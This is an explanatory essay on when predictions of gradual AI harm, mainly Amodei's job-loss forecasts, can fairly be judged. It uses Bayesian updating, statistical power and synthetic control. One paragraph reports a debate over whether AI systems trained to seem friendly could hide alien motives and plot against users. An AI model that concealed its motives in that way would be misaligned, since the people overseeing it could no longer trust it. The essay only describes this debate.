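# When Predictions of Gradual Harm from AI Can Fairly Be Judged

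## What a fair verdict on an AI prediction requires

Economists, company executives and philosophers have predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) will cut employment, damage shared knowledge, or concentrate power in few hands. Most of these predictions describe a gradual harm, one that builds up over years with no single event to mark its arrival. Other people then judge them right or wrong, sometimes within months. Whether those verdicts are fair depends on how the forecaster worded the prediction and how quickly the evidence comes in.

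A forecast from May 2025 illustrates both points. After interviewing Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, the news site Axios paraphrased him in *Behind the Curtain* (2025) as saying that AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Amodei's quoted words are looser. He describes a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows 10 percent a year and "20% of people don't have jobs".

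The wording soon changed, both in Amodei's restatements and in other people's retellings. A day later, the title of a CNN video (2025) said AI could wipe out "all" such jobs. By September, Axios' *Jobs crisis in plain sight* (2025) had kept the figure of one half but dropped the dates and replaced the unemployment percentages with the word "soaring". In November, Amodei repeated the warning on the television programme *60 Minutes*. CBS News gave the period as the next five years, and Quartz quoted the condition "Without intervention" from the same interview.

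In a January 2026 essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei's forecast was that AI "will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1 ...". "Will" is firmer than "could", but "disrupt" is much weaker than "wipe out", since a disrupted job may still exist. The same month, Fortune (2026) reported Amodei telling a Davos audience that half of white-collar jobs would disappear, without limiting the claim to entry-level jobs.

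Amodei took a milder position in May 2026, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. He argued that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people spend all their time on the other 10 percent and produce far more, though AI was also moving faster than earlier technologies. A month later he suggested that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*.

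Anyone judging Amodei's prediction has to pick one of these versions, and the one from May 2025 is the most detailed. A fair verdict on it needs a measurable outcome, a date, a counterfactual, and data precise enough to show the effect.

### An outcome and a date

The unemployment half of the forecast is easier to check, because the US government publishes a rate every month. The other half is harder because no standard statistical category matches "entry-level white-collar", so each analyst has to build one. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025) looked at younger workers in occupations such as software engineering and customer service. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's own institute, modelled the US economy up to 2030 and grouped management, professional, sales and office jobs as "cognitive occupations". That class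 includes nurses and teachers and covers 62.4 percent of workers.

"Wipe out" is no better defined. It could mean all the jobs that employers cut, or the fall in total jobs after counting new ones. A commentator quoted in Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) estimated that losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs over five years would equal about six weeks of normal labour-market churn. The comparison is reassuring only if displaced workers find new work as easily as other job-changers do, because ordinary churn consists largely of people leaving jobs that someone else then fills.

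One part of the forecast can also come true without the other. Suppose that "white-collar" means the cognitive occupations, that unemployment starts at 4.2 percent (the rate in June 2026), and that nobody who loses a job finds another. Losing half of the entry-level white-collar jobs would then raise unemployment to 10 percent only if about a fifth of white-collar jobs were entry-level, and to 20 percent only if about half were.

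A fair verdict must also consider pay, because someone who watched only the unemployment rate could mistake a real harm for a false alarm. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent, just inside Amodei's range. When the economists reran the scenario with fully flexible wages, unemployment was 3.1 percent, lower than the 3.8 percent they assume without AI, but pay in cognitive occupations ended 42 percent below its no-AI path.

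The May 2025 version sets a deadline of May 2030, five years after the interview. The one-year end of its range passed in May 2026 without settling the prediction. Later versions make the deadline less clear, because "within five years" refers to a later date each time someone repeats it. Counted from the *60 Minutes* broadcast, the five years end in November 2030. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) repeated the phrase in its headline on 25 November 2026, and a reader might take that to mean November 2031. It is fair to hold a forecaster to the first dated version and treat each later one as a new forecast.

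Even when the outcome and the date are settled, "could" doesn't give a probability. If unemployment is 5 percent in May 2030, Amodei can say he only called a rise possible. If it is 12 percent, someone who used "could" while privately giving the rise one chance in twenty can claim as much credit as someone who thought it likely.

### What would have happened anyway

Unemployment can reach 10 percent for reasons unrelated to AI, as it did in the US after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when the rate doubled from 5 percent. If a recession took the rate to 11 percent in 2028, unemployment would reach the level Amodei predicted, but his claim that AI would cause it might still be false. In a boom, new hiring could hide real job losses from AI.

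A judge therefore needs a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the change under study. People can only estimate this. Korinek and colleagues explicitly assume that without AI, unemployment would stay at 3.8 percent and the economy would grow 2 percent a year. They leave out recessions, so their counterfactual is smoother than a real economy would be.

Economists cannot observe a United States without AI, so they compare groups of workers within the country. They group workers by AI exposure, a score for how much people could use, or already use, AI to do an occupation's tasks. Yank-Jacobs (2026) explains in *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?* that, to measure potential use, researchers break a job into tasks and count a task as exposed if AI can speed it up by 50 percent or more. OpenAI researchers using such a measure in 2023 found that 19 percent of jobs could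 have at least half of their tasks exposed.

The "already do" version is based on records of AI use. Korinek and colleagues take these records from earlier work at Anthropic, which scores each occupation by the share of its task time spent on tasks with significant work-related use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Use that only assists a worker counts half. The average score is 0.22 in cognitive occupations and 0.01 in all others. Claude is one of several AI assistants, so the score is a proxy for overall AI use.

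A high score does not mean that a job will disappear. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* uses a nurse as its example. AI may chart a patient's vital signs and help with discharge instructions, but it cannot bathe the patient. The nurse may also gain the new task of checking how well an AI sorts arriving patients by urgency.

Economists can use exposure scores to estimate AI's effect through difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. Suppose unemployment rises from 3 to 4 percent among highly exposed workers and from 5 to 5.5 percent among less exposed workers. Economists would attribute half a point of the highly exposed workers' increase to whatever raised unemployment in both groups, and the remaining half point would be their estimate of AI's effect. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics,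 made this kind of comparison in July 2026 and found no worsening among exposed workers relative to less exposed ones.

Difference-in-differences assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without AI, which nobody can check directly. If higher interest rates hurt software firms more than hospitals, the assumption would fail and the damage would look like an effect of AI. The method also fails when AI affects the comparison group. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, pay in cognitive occupations ends 11.5 percent below its no-AI path, while pay in other occupations ends 33.6 percent above its own. The method would show a gap of about 45 points, roughly four times what cognitive workers lost. If laid-off workers instead spent less and caused layoffs everywhere, both groups would suffer and the method could show no effect.

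### Data precise enough to show the effect

An effect can be real and still too small to show up in the available figures. Anthropic researchers, whose work Fortune (2026) described in March, said their method would clearly detect a doubling of unemployment from 3 to 6 percent in the most exposed quarter of occupations. The same doubling would be much harder to see in national figures. If those occupations held a quarter of the labour force, it would raise the overall rate by only three quarters of a point, from 4.2 to about 5 percent, and an ordinary slowdown can do that. Restricting the group to entry-level workers, the people Amodei was talking about, leaves fewer people in the survey sample and makes the figure noisier.

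Timing also matters because, as Yank-Jacobs points out, monthly jobs data show what happened but not why, and economists often have to wait for more data before they can isolate a cause. Yank-Jacobs quotes the economist Pedro Serodio, who says that national statistical systems were never meant to track the movement of tasks to AI month by month. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) lists the ability to see such disruption as it develops among the foundations for its other proposals.

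### When a verdict comes due

The evaluation horizon is the time between a prediction, or a technology's arrival, and the point when there is first enough data to judge whether the prediction holds. It may differ from the forecaster's deadline. A forecast that something will happen "within five years" can come true in the second year, but it can't be judged false until the five years have passed and the statistics for the final month are published.

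The size of the effect matters too, since a large one shows up sooner. In Korinek and colleagues' model, unemployment at the start of 2030 is 3.9 percent in the modest scenario, 4.6 percent in the substantial one and 11.9 percent in the extreme one, but almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. The economists wrote that, as of September 2026, they could not rule out any of the three. This is partly by design, because every scenario starts from the same mid-2026 readings of AI use. Still, the muted labour-market data of 2026 fit a small effect and the beginning of a large one about equally well. Anthropic's economists told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two could show which path is unfolding, though other economic shocks might obscure the early signals.

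A verdict that a prediction was right or wrong is premature if it comes before the evaluation horizon. Amodei's forecast has drawn premature verdicts of both kinds. In September 2025, four months into the forecast's sixty-month window, Axios described a jobs crisis "unfolding in plain sight", based on private talks with 20 chief executives who said they were reducing their hiring ambitions. In July 2026, fourteen months into the window, Fortune wrote in a headline that Amodei "was wrong".

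McCrory, whose analysis prompted the Fortune headline, was more careful. He saw no significant impact so far, and did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI". This forecast has an outcome, a date and a counterfactual, and lacks only a number for "noticeably". A premature verdict may turn out to be correct, but the data available when it was made could not yet support it.

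### Abrupt and gradual harms

Predictions of sudden harm are easier to judge than predictions of gradual harm. If someone predicts that an AI-driven cyberattack will black out a continent by 2030, everyone will know whether it happened. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction between two kinds of existential risk, meaning risks of human extinction or a permanent collapse of human prospects. In the decisive kind, a single superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe that spreads quickly through every part of society. In the accumulative kind, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that reinforce one another and weaken society's resilience, until a triggering event brings an unrecoverable collapse.

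Job losses are much less serious than extinction, and a gradual harm need not end in a triggering event. Kasirzadeh's contrast still applies because the damage can be well advanced before there is any newsworthy event with a clear date.

Forecasters mostly expect AI to affect work gradually, because employers adopt it task by task and can shrink a workforce by leaving vacancies unfilled. Shared knowledge would also erode gradually, as each convincing fake makes people a little less able to verify what they see. Power would shift slowly because, according to Amodei, ordinary people's leverage in a democracy depends on the economic value they create, which would decline as AI took over more of their work.

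The May 2025 forecast is hard to classify as either gradual or sudden. Axios described executives replacing staff "almost overnight" and reported a common view that the change would come "gradually and then suddenly". On that path, believers and sceptics would both expect several quiet years at first.

Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that nobody could track accumulative harms by arguing that monitors could watch for early warning signals and critical thresholds. The paper leaves the values of those thresholds to other work. In its sketch of an accumulating harm, there are temporary recoveries on the way to collapse, so a judge who checked during a recovery could easily conclude that the danger had passed.

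## Probability theory: what the absence of harm so far proves

A year without the predicted harm is evidence against a prediction. The evidence is stronger if the forecaster thought such a year was unlikely. For example, a year without a disaster shows that a prediction of one by Christmas was wrong, but it barely weakens a prediction of one in the 2030s. The calculation is simplest for harms that happen on a specific date, and it also works for gradual harms with one substitution.

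### Harms that arrive as events

Statisticians describe a forecast of this kind with a survival function, S(t), the probability the forecaster gives to no harm by time t. It starts at 1 and falls over the period in which the forecaster expected harm.

Suppose a forecaster is sure that an event will happen between one and five years from now, and thinks every moment in that window equally likely. The window comes from Amodei's May 2025 forecast of job losses, although he said they "could" happen and they are not a single event. The forecaster's S(t) is 1 for the first year, then falls as (5 − t)/4 to 0 at year five. For a rival who says the event will never happen, S(t) is always 1.

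An observer who starts with 50 percent belief in each of them can update by Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the belief in each hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis gave to what the observer then saw, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100 percent:

belief in the forecaster after t quiet years = 0.5 × S(t) / (0.5 × S(t) + 0.5 × 1) = S(t) / (1 + S(t))

After 14 months, S is 0.96 and belief in the forecast has fallen by only one percentage point, to 49 percent, which is too little to refute the forecast. After 18 months, S is 0.875 and belief is 47 percent. After three years they are 0.5 and 33 percent, and after four and a half years 0.125 and 11 percent. Belief then falls to zero over the last six months.

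The forecaster in that example is certain the event will happen within the window but has no view about when. Most forecasters are less sure, and some expect the danger to grow. The table shows how strongly, in percent, the same observer should believe each of four forecasts. Each starts at 50 percent against a rival who says "never".

| Forecast for years one to five | 14 months | 18 months | 3 years | 4½ years | 5 years |
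|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to happen, all dates equally likely | 49 | 47 | 33 | 11 | 0 |
| Certain to happen, chance rising in a straight line from zero | 50 | 50 | 43 | 19 | 0 |
| 50 percent chance of happening, all dates equally likely | 49 | 48 | 43 | 36 | 33 |
| 10 percent chance of happening, all dates equally likely | 50 | 50 | 49 | 48 | 47 |

In the bottom row, a forecaster who gave the event one chance in ten loses only three points if the whole five years pass without it, so its absence can never count much against the forecast. If the event did occur, it would refute "never", and it would raise the odds tenfold even against a more careful rival who had allowed a 1 percent chance. When a forecast says only that harm "could" happen, without giving a probability, nobody can tell which row applies.

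Time without harm may also be the wrong thing to measure. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* responds to the complaint that people worried about each new size of AI system and each one turned out to be safe. It compares these people to a doctor who says that nobody has confirmed 100 mg of an experimental drug to be safe, and when the patient survives, says the same of 250 mg, and so on up to the dose that kills. If danger depends on how powerful the systems are, years without harm from weaker systems are little evidence that stronger ones are safe.

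The analogy defends only doctors who warned of a small risk per dose. Suppose we start out 50 percent confident in a doctor's warning, and the alternative is that the drug is harmless. If the doctor gave each dose a 1 percent chance of killing the patient, four safe doses lower our confidence to 49 percent. If the doctor said 30 percent, they lower it to 19 percent. A run of safe doses therefore counts much more against "this will probably kill you" than against "we have not confirmed that this is safe," though the two sound alike in a warning.

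### The hope function

People do this kind of updating badly. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) asked students to imagine looking for a letter that has an 80 percent chance of being in a desk with eight equally likely drawers and a 20 percent chance of being elsewhere. The students had to judge, after the searcher had opened drawer after drawer and found nothing, how likely it was that the letter was in the desk at all and how likely that it was in the next drawer.

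As more drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls, while the chance that it is in the next drawer rises. With n drawers, a starting chance L that the letter is in the desk and i empty drawers so far, the first chance is (n − i)L / (n − iL) and the second is L / (n − iL). The 20 percent chance that the letter is not in the desk can be pictured as two extra drawers that nobody can open. Before the search, the chance is 80 percent for the desk and 10 percent for the first drawer. After seven empty drawers, one drawer is left to try and two are locked, so the chance that the letter is in the last drawer, and therefore in the desk, is one in three.

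Of the 61 students in the main experiment, 35 saw that the overall chance of finding the item in the desk falls as drawers come up empty, and 27 saw that the chance of finding it in the next drawer rises. Only 12 got both directions right, and nobody got the numbers right. In two thirds of the answers, students had held one of the quantities fixed. Some kept the chance for the whole desk at 80 percent however many drawers came up empty. Others kept the chance for each drawer at 10 percent, so they took off ten points for each empty one and arrived at 10 percent after seven, when the correct figure is 33.

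Both mistakes have counterparts among people who judge AI forecasts. A believer who holds the overall chance fixed learns nothing from years without harm. A critic who subtracts a fixed amount for each such year gives up too early. In the one-to-five-year example, this critic would be down to 25 percent at year three, when the correct figure is 33. Explaining the logic had limited success. When Falk and colleagues drew the desk with two locked drawers, 18 of 54 students solved the problem, but none of the 54 then solved an identical one about waiting for a bus. The students were solving puzzles about a letter or a bus, and the researchers suspected that people might reason differently about a wait for something they dread, such as the return of a tumour.

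The same formula implies that, with each year that passes without the event, an observer should trust the forecaster less but, until the deadline, consider the event more likely in the next twelve months. With four possible years and a starting belief of 50 percent, the chance of the event in the coming year is 1 in 8 at the start of year one, then 1 in 7, 1 in 6 and, at the start of the final year, 1 in 5.

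### Harms that build up

For a gradual harm, economists estimate a shortfall instead of looking for a date, such as how far employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen below what it would have been without AI. They then ask whether the gap is too big to be due to chance. That depends on the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate.

*Minimum Detectable Effects* (Bloom, 1995) gave evaluators of job-training programmes a simple way to report an experiment's sensitivity. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that has a stated chance, usually 80 percent, of producing a statistically significant result.

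A study has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that is about 2.8 times its standard error. By convention, economists call an estimate significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone would push it that far only 5 percent of the time. Estimates scatter evenly around the truth, so a true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would produce a significant estimate only half the time. To do so 80 percent of the time, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80 percent of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. Ioannidis, Stanley and Doucouliagos (2016) use the sum, 2.8, to decide whether a study is adequate in *The power of bias in economics research*.

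Bloom's multiple is 2.49. It comes from a test for an effect in one direction only, which lowers the significance threshold to 1.65 standard errors. Bloom thought such a test was right for deciding whether a programme does what its designers intended. AI might raise employment or cut it, so the two-sided multiple of 2.8 is fairer here.

The multiple applies to the true effect, not the estimate. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains that a study with a minimum detectable effect of 2.8 points may well produce a statistically significant estimate of 2.2.

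In Bloom's formula, the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Even that assumes people's outcomes vary independently. *Statistical Power for Estimating Treatment Effects Using Difference-in-Differences* (2021) identifies clustering, the tendency of people in the same group to move together, as a factor that can greatly affect precision. If a rise in interest rates hits every estate agent at once, surveying more estate agents will not average out the effect.

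### Three paths to the same harm

Suppose that within ten years AI will make employment in some group about 10 points lower than it would otherwise have been, and that economists can measure this shortfall with a standard error of 1 point. They can then reliably detect a shortfall of 2.8 points, but how soon it reaches that size depends on how it grows over the ten years.

If the shortfall grows by a steady 1 point a year, it reaches 2.8 points at year 2.8. If it follows an S-curve such as 10/(1 + e^(5 − t)), where t is the year, it grows slowly at first, fastest in year five, and then levels off. It is about half a point after two years and passes 2.8 points at about year 4.1. If the shortfall stays at zero until employers all reorganise in year eight, nobody can detect it before then, however good the data.

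Assuming a constant standard error understates the uncertainty. Economists estimate what would have happened without AI by projecting from the years before it, and the further they project, the less certain the estimate becomes. If the standard error starts at 1 point and grows by 0.2 points a year, the detectable shortfall after t years is 2.8 × (1 + 0.2t) points.

| Path of the shortfall | Detectable, constant standard error | Detectable, standard error growing 0.2 a year |
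|---|---|---|
| Steady, 1 point a year | year 2.8 | year 6.4 |
| S-curve | year 4.1 | year 5.3 |
| Step in year eight | year 8 | year 8 |

The top two have switched places. The detectable shortfall now rises by 0.56 points a year, a little over half as fast as the steady harm, so the steady harm takes much longer to overtake it. The S-curve overtakes the detectable shortfall sooner than the steady harm does because it climbs steeply in the middle years.

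If the standard error grows by more than about 0.26 points a year, the steady path is no longer detectable within the ten years. Above about 0.36 (1 divided by 2.8), it is never detectable, even if the shortfall keeps growing. For the other two paths, that limit is slightly lower, at about 0.31 for the S-curve and 0.32 for the step. A detectable shortfall can also become undetectable later. If the standard error grows by 0.2 points a year, a shortfall that levels off at 10 points falls back below the detectable size at around year 13, so an economist who first looked then would probably miss a harm that was detectable at year eight.

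Scientists who monitor the atmosphere meet the same difficulty, and they have worked out the waiting times. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give a formula for the years of monthly data needed to detect a steady trend:

years = [3.3 × (noise / trend per year) × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3)

The 3.3 plays the same role as the 2.8 above, but it is larger because it is set for a 90 percent chance of detection. The noise is the typical month-to-month variation, and φ (phi) measures how strongly an unusual month tends to be followed by another like it. With noise of 10 percent, a trend of 5 percent a decade takes 16.3 years to detect if the months are independent and 23.4 years if φ is 0.5, so ignoring the correlation would underestimate the wait by about seven years.

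A run of related bad months looks like a trend, so a real trend takes longer to detect. Weatherhead and colleagues also found that a sudden jump in the data, from a volcanic eruption or a new instrument, can lengthen that time by half or more. A pandemic or a redesigned survey can cause similar jumps in labour statistics.

### What an insignificant result is worth

The update for gradual harms uses the same rule as before, with the chance of an insignificant result in place of S(t). Suppose the standard error is still 1 point and a study at year two finds nothing significant. That result had a 95 percent chance if there is no harm, a 92 percent chance on the S-curve and a 48 percent chance on the steady path. An observer who began with 50 percent belief in the S-curve against no harm should now be at 49 percent. One who began with 50 percent belief in the steady path against no harm should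 be at 34 percent, and would fall to about 1 percent if an independent study at year four also found nothing significant.

The same published finding can therefore be almost no evidence against one prediction and substantial evidence against another. Anyone judging a prediction also needs to know how wide the uncertainty was. *Two Kinds of Nothing* (2026) compares two invented finance studies with the same p-value, about 0.5. Neither result is statistically significant, which means only that the data did not rule out an effect of zero. Study A's range of plausible values excludes every effect large enough to matter, while Study B's includes large effects in both directions.

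Researchers can make a null result useful by stating what it rules out. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), an experiment on whether visible popularity leads more people to download software, the standard error on average downloads was about 30,800. Multiplying by 1.96 + 0.84 gives a minimum detectable effect of 86,200 downloads. That is only 0.03 standard deviations, but more than three times the median product's 23,900 downloads. The experiment measured the median far more precisely. It could detect a change of 0.4 percent there, almost all of it the 100 downloads that the experiment itself had added. Anyone quoting the precision of an employment study should say which outcome it refers to, in units people can picture.

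Abadie (2020), in *Statistical Nonsignificance in Empirical Economics*, makes a good argument that null results deserve more attention than they get. In the paper's model, readers learn only whether a result was significant. Their belief before the study must equal the average of the beliefs they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is, so the less likely result has to move belief further. The shift in belief after an insignificant result, divided by the shift after a significant one, equals the chance of significance divided by the chance of insignificance. An insignificant result is therefore more informative whenever the reader had thought significance more likely than not.

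The steady path at year two illustrates the formula. If that path and no harm start out equally likely, the chance of a significant result is 28 percent and the chance of a null result is 72 percent, a ratio of about 0.4. A null result lowers belief in the steady path by 16 points, to 34 percent, and a significant result raises it by 41 points, to 91 percent. The ratio of 16 to 41 is also about 0.4. Null results shift belief more than significant ones only after about year 3.6 on the steady path, or year 4.4 on the S-curve.

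Abadie thinks economists are usually past that point, because their datasets are large and they rarely have reason to believe that an effect is exactly zero. In a calibration based on replications of 18 laboratory experiments, Abadie put the chance of significance at 56 percent, which made null results about 29 percent more informative. Abadie acknowledges that the 56 percent figure may be too high, because journals had chosen to publish the experiments.

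Surveys of the literature seem to show the opposite. Ioannidis and colleagues examined some 64,000 estimates from 159 areas of economics and found a median power of 18 percent or less, meaning the typical study had at best an 18 percent chance of detecting the effect it was looking for. A later survey of 31 leading economics journals, whose abstract Marginal Revolution's *Department of Uh-Oh, economic research edition* (2024) reprints, found a median power of 7 percent. In political science, Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues found about 10 percent.

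The two findings are compatible because they concern different chances. The surveys measure the chance of detecting the average effect in each literature, while Abadie's chance covers every effect a reader thought possible, including large ones. In one of Abadie's examples, the chance of detecting the average effect is 17 percent, and the chance across all possible effects is 85 percent. A null result teaches a reader a lot if they thought AI might do anything from nothing to halving employment, because it rules out the largest effects, but very little if they were choosing between no effect and a modest one.

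Abadie advises looking beyond significance to the estimate and its confidence interval, the range of values the data do not reject. An earlier version of the paper, *On Statistical Non-Significance* (Abadie, 2018), also considers testing whether an effect lies within a band around zero. In large samples, a null result on that test rules out effects outside the band, which is close to what most people mean by "it didn't happen".

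Low power also undermines claims that the harm has already begun. On the steady path at year one, the true shortfall is 1 point and a study has a 17 percent chance of a significant result. Any study that finds a significant shortfall must have estimated at least 1.96 points, nearly double the truth. Ioannidis and colleagues concluded that nearly 80 percent of reported effects in economics are exaggerated, typically by a factor of two, and a third of them by a factor of four or more. Even if there is no harm, when 20 teams look for it independently, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one gets a significant result.

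### The "not yet" objection

This arithmetic could serve as a permanent excuse. Someone who predicts gradual harm can always say "not yet", because any year without harm is consistent with harm that grows more slowly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts defended their political forecasts in much the same way. CXO Advisory's summary of his book lists "off on timing" among their standard defences, along with the close call and bad luck.

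Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make a version of this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), an attack on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about AI killing everyone. The book predicts sudden harm, but the same reasoning applies to gradual harm. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none about earlier ones. Its S(t) stays at 1 until the harm occurs, so the absence of harm so far is no evidence against it. They also argue that the theory's S(t) should already have fallen, because if training gave AI systems alien motives, people who use these systems every day should have caught them plotting by now. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the behaviour of a model trained to seem friendly is weak evidence about its motives. The two sides disagree about what the theory implied about early systems, and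 nobody had written that down in a form both accept.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself* pointed out that people who predict no doom make no short-term predictions either. Karl Popper held that scientific claims must be open to refutation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives "unicorns exist" as an example of a claim that fails this test, since observers could verify it but no search for unicorns is ever complete. "AI will one day cause mass unemployment" fails for the same reason. The claim that AI will never cause mass unemployment could be refuted by one decade in which it did, but no number of decades without it would prove the claim.

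The best reply is to replace the undated claim with one that names, before the data come in, a date, an indicator, and a result that will count as failure. Someone who expects the steady path could predict a shortfall of about 5 points at year five, and agree to have been wrong if the whole confidence interval then lies below 4 points. With a standard error of 1 point, the forecaster would fail this test 98 percent of the time if AI has done nothing, and about once in 650 times if the steady path is right. If the standard error has grown to 2 points by then, the forecaster would fail only 52 percent of the time even if AI has done nothing. The two sides need to do this arithmetic before the date, or they may agree on a test that settles nothing. Sceptics should likewise name in advance a shortfall that would make them concede.

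"Not yet" is a fair answer when the forecaster's stated curve gave the quiet a high probability, and an evasion when it did not.

Committing to a dated forecast lets evidence refute that forecast, but not the idea behind it. Suppose an observer gives a 25 percent probability to each of the three paths (steady harm, an S-curve, and a step in year eight) and 25 percent to no harm, and a study at year four finds nothing significant. The steady path drops to 1 percent and the S-curve to 11. The step and no harm rise to 44 percent each, because both predicted this result. The probability of some kind of harm has fallen from 75 percent to 56, and most of what remains is on the step, which nobody can test until year eight.

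A forecaster may also attach a condition, such as "without intervention". If governments then subsidise hiring and the shortfall never appears, the forecaster can credit the subsidy, and the two sides are again arguing about what would have happened without it. Someone who sincerely expects job losses to come late and suddenly has no early result to offer as a test. They can only name an indicator that should change first, such as how many firms have handed whole tasks to AI, and that test works only if the indicator does change before job losses do.

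## Synthetic control: building the world without the change

A judgment about a gradual harm can only be as reliable as the estimate of what would have happened without the change. When a change affects a whole country or state, often no single other place is similar enough to serve as a comparison. Economists may then combine several places into a synthetic control, a weighted average chosen to match the affected place before the change. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to estimate the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country, comparing it with a combination of two other Spanish regions. Economists have since used the method to study minimum wages, gun laws and populist governments.

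### How the method works

*Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie 2020), a guide published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2021, sets out the steps. The place where the change happened is the treated unit, and the unaffected places that might stand in for it form the donor pool. The researcher gives each donor a weight of zero or more, and the weights must add up to one.

Number the treated unit 1 and the donors 2 to n, and write Yⱼ(t) for the outcome in unit j in year t. If wⱼ is the weight of donor j, the estimate of what the treated unit's outcome would have been in year t without the change is

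w₂Y₂(t) + w₃Y₃(t) + … + wₙYₙ(t)

The estimated effect is the gap between Y₁(t), which everyone can observe, and this sum.

The weights come entirely from the years before the change. The researcher picks some predictors of the outcome, such as past income and schooling, and looks for the mixture of donors that comes closest to the treated unit on all of them. Formally, the best weights make this total as small as possible:

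v₁[x₁(1) − w₂x₁(2) − … − wₙx₁(n)]² + … + vₖ[xₖ(1) − w₂xₖ(2) − … − wₙxₖ(n)]²

Here k is the number of predictors, xₕ(j) is the value of predictor h in unit j, and vₕ is a positive number for how much predictor h matters. One way to set the vₕ is to split the years before the change into halves, compute weights from the earlier half, and keep the values of vₕ whose mixture best predicts the later half.

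Suppose unemployment is the only predictor, the treated region has a rate of 6 percent, and two donors have rates of 4 and 9 percent. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 match the region exactly. If the region's rate were 10 percent, no mixture could match it, because an average cannot exceed its largest member. An ordinary regression could still produce a match by giving the donors weights of −0.2 and 1.2, but it would be extrapolating beyond the data. Synthetic control does not allow such weights, so a bad match stays visible, and Abadie advises against using the method in that case.

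A gap after the change proves little by itself, since the mixture might have drifted away from the treated unit anyway. Researchers therefore run placebo tests. They pretend that the change happened to one of the donors, build a synthetic version of that donor, and measure the gap. After doing this for every donor, they know how large gaps become when nothing has happened. Some donors never had a good match in the first place, so the researchers compare ratios:

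r(j) = typical gap in unit j after the change / typical gap in unit j before it

The typical gap is the square root of the average squared gap. The p-value is the share of all n units, including the treated one, whose ratio is at least as large as the treated unit's. The smallest possible p is 1/n, when the treated unit ranks first, so with fewer than 19 donors p cannot be as low as the conventional threshold of 0.05, however large the effect.

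### West Germany after reunification

In October 1990 West Germany merged with East Germany, where output per person was about a third as high. *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2011 draft, published in 2015) estimates what the merger cost West Germans in gross domestic product (GDP) per person, using data from 1960 to 2003 with other rich countries as donors.

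In the published version, the donor pool had 16 countries. The synthetic West Germany was 0.42 Austria, 0.22 United States, 0.16 Japan, 0.11 Switzerland and 0.09 the Netherlands, and the other 11 countries had weights of zero. The table shows averages for 1981–1990, using corrected figures from Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2025), *Supplementary Appendix to Erratum*.

| | West Germany | Synthetic West Germany | Austria alone | All 16 donors, weighted by population |
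|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person (dollars) | 15,809 | 15,802 | 14,817 | 15,038 |
| Trade as a share of GDP (percent) | 56.8 | 56.9 | 74.6 | 35.3 |
| Inflation (percent) | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.7 |

The mixture matches West Germany much better than Austria or the average donor does, except on inflation. West Germany had the lowest inflation in the sample, so no average of other countries could be that low.

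These estimates of the effect come from the 2011 draft, whose synthetic West Germany mixed the same five countries in slightly different proportions. For the first two years there was almost no gap. West Germans were slightly richer than their synthetic counterparts, which fits accounts of a boom in demand just after reunification. The gap opened in 1992 and grew until the data ended in 2003, when synthetic West Germany was about 11 percent richer than the real one. Over the whole period, the loss averaged about $1,400 per person per year, or 7 percent of the 1990 level.

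Anyone who had judged the cost of reunification at the end of 1991 would have found none, however good their data.

Abadie then tested the result by pretending that reunification had happened in 1980. The weights now came only from data before 1980, but the mixture still followed West Germany closely through the 1980s. The gap opened around the real date and was only somewhat smaller than in the original estimate. This is good evidence that the method was not producing false gaps and that the 1990s were unusual for West Germany, though it cannot show that reunification was the only unusual thing about them.

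Francis (2025), in *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"*, pointed out that the study's published GDP figures were in current dollars, although the article described them as inflation-adjusted. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2025), in *Erratum*, acknowledged the mistake but argued that it did not matter much, since dividing both series by the same price index leaves the percentage gap unchanged. When they adjusted for inflation before choosing the weights, the weights barely changed.

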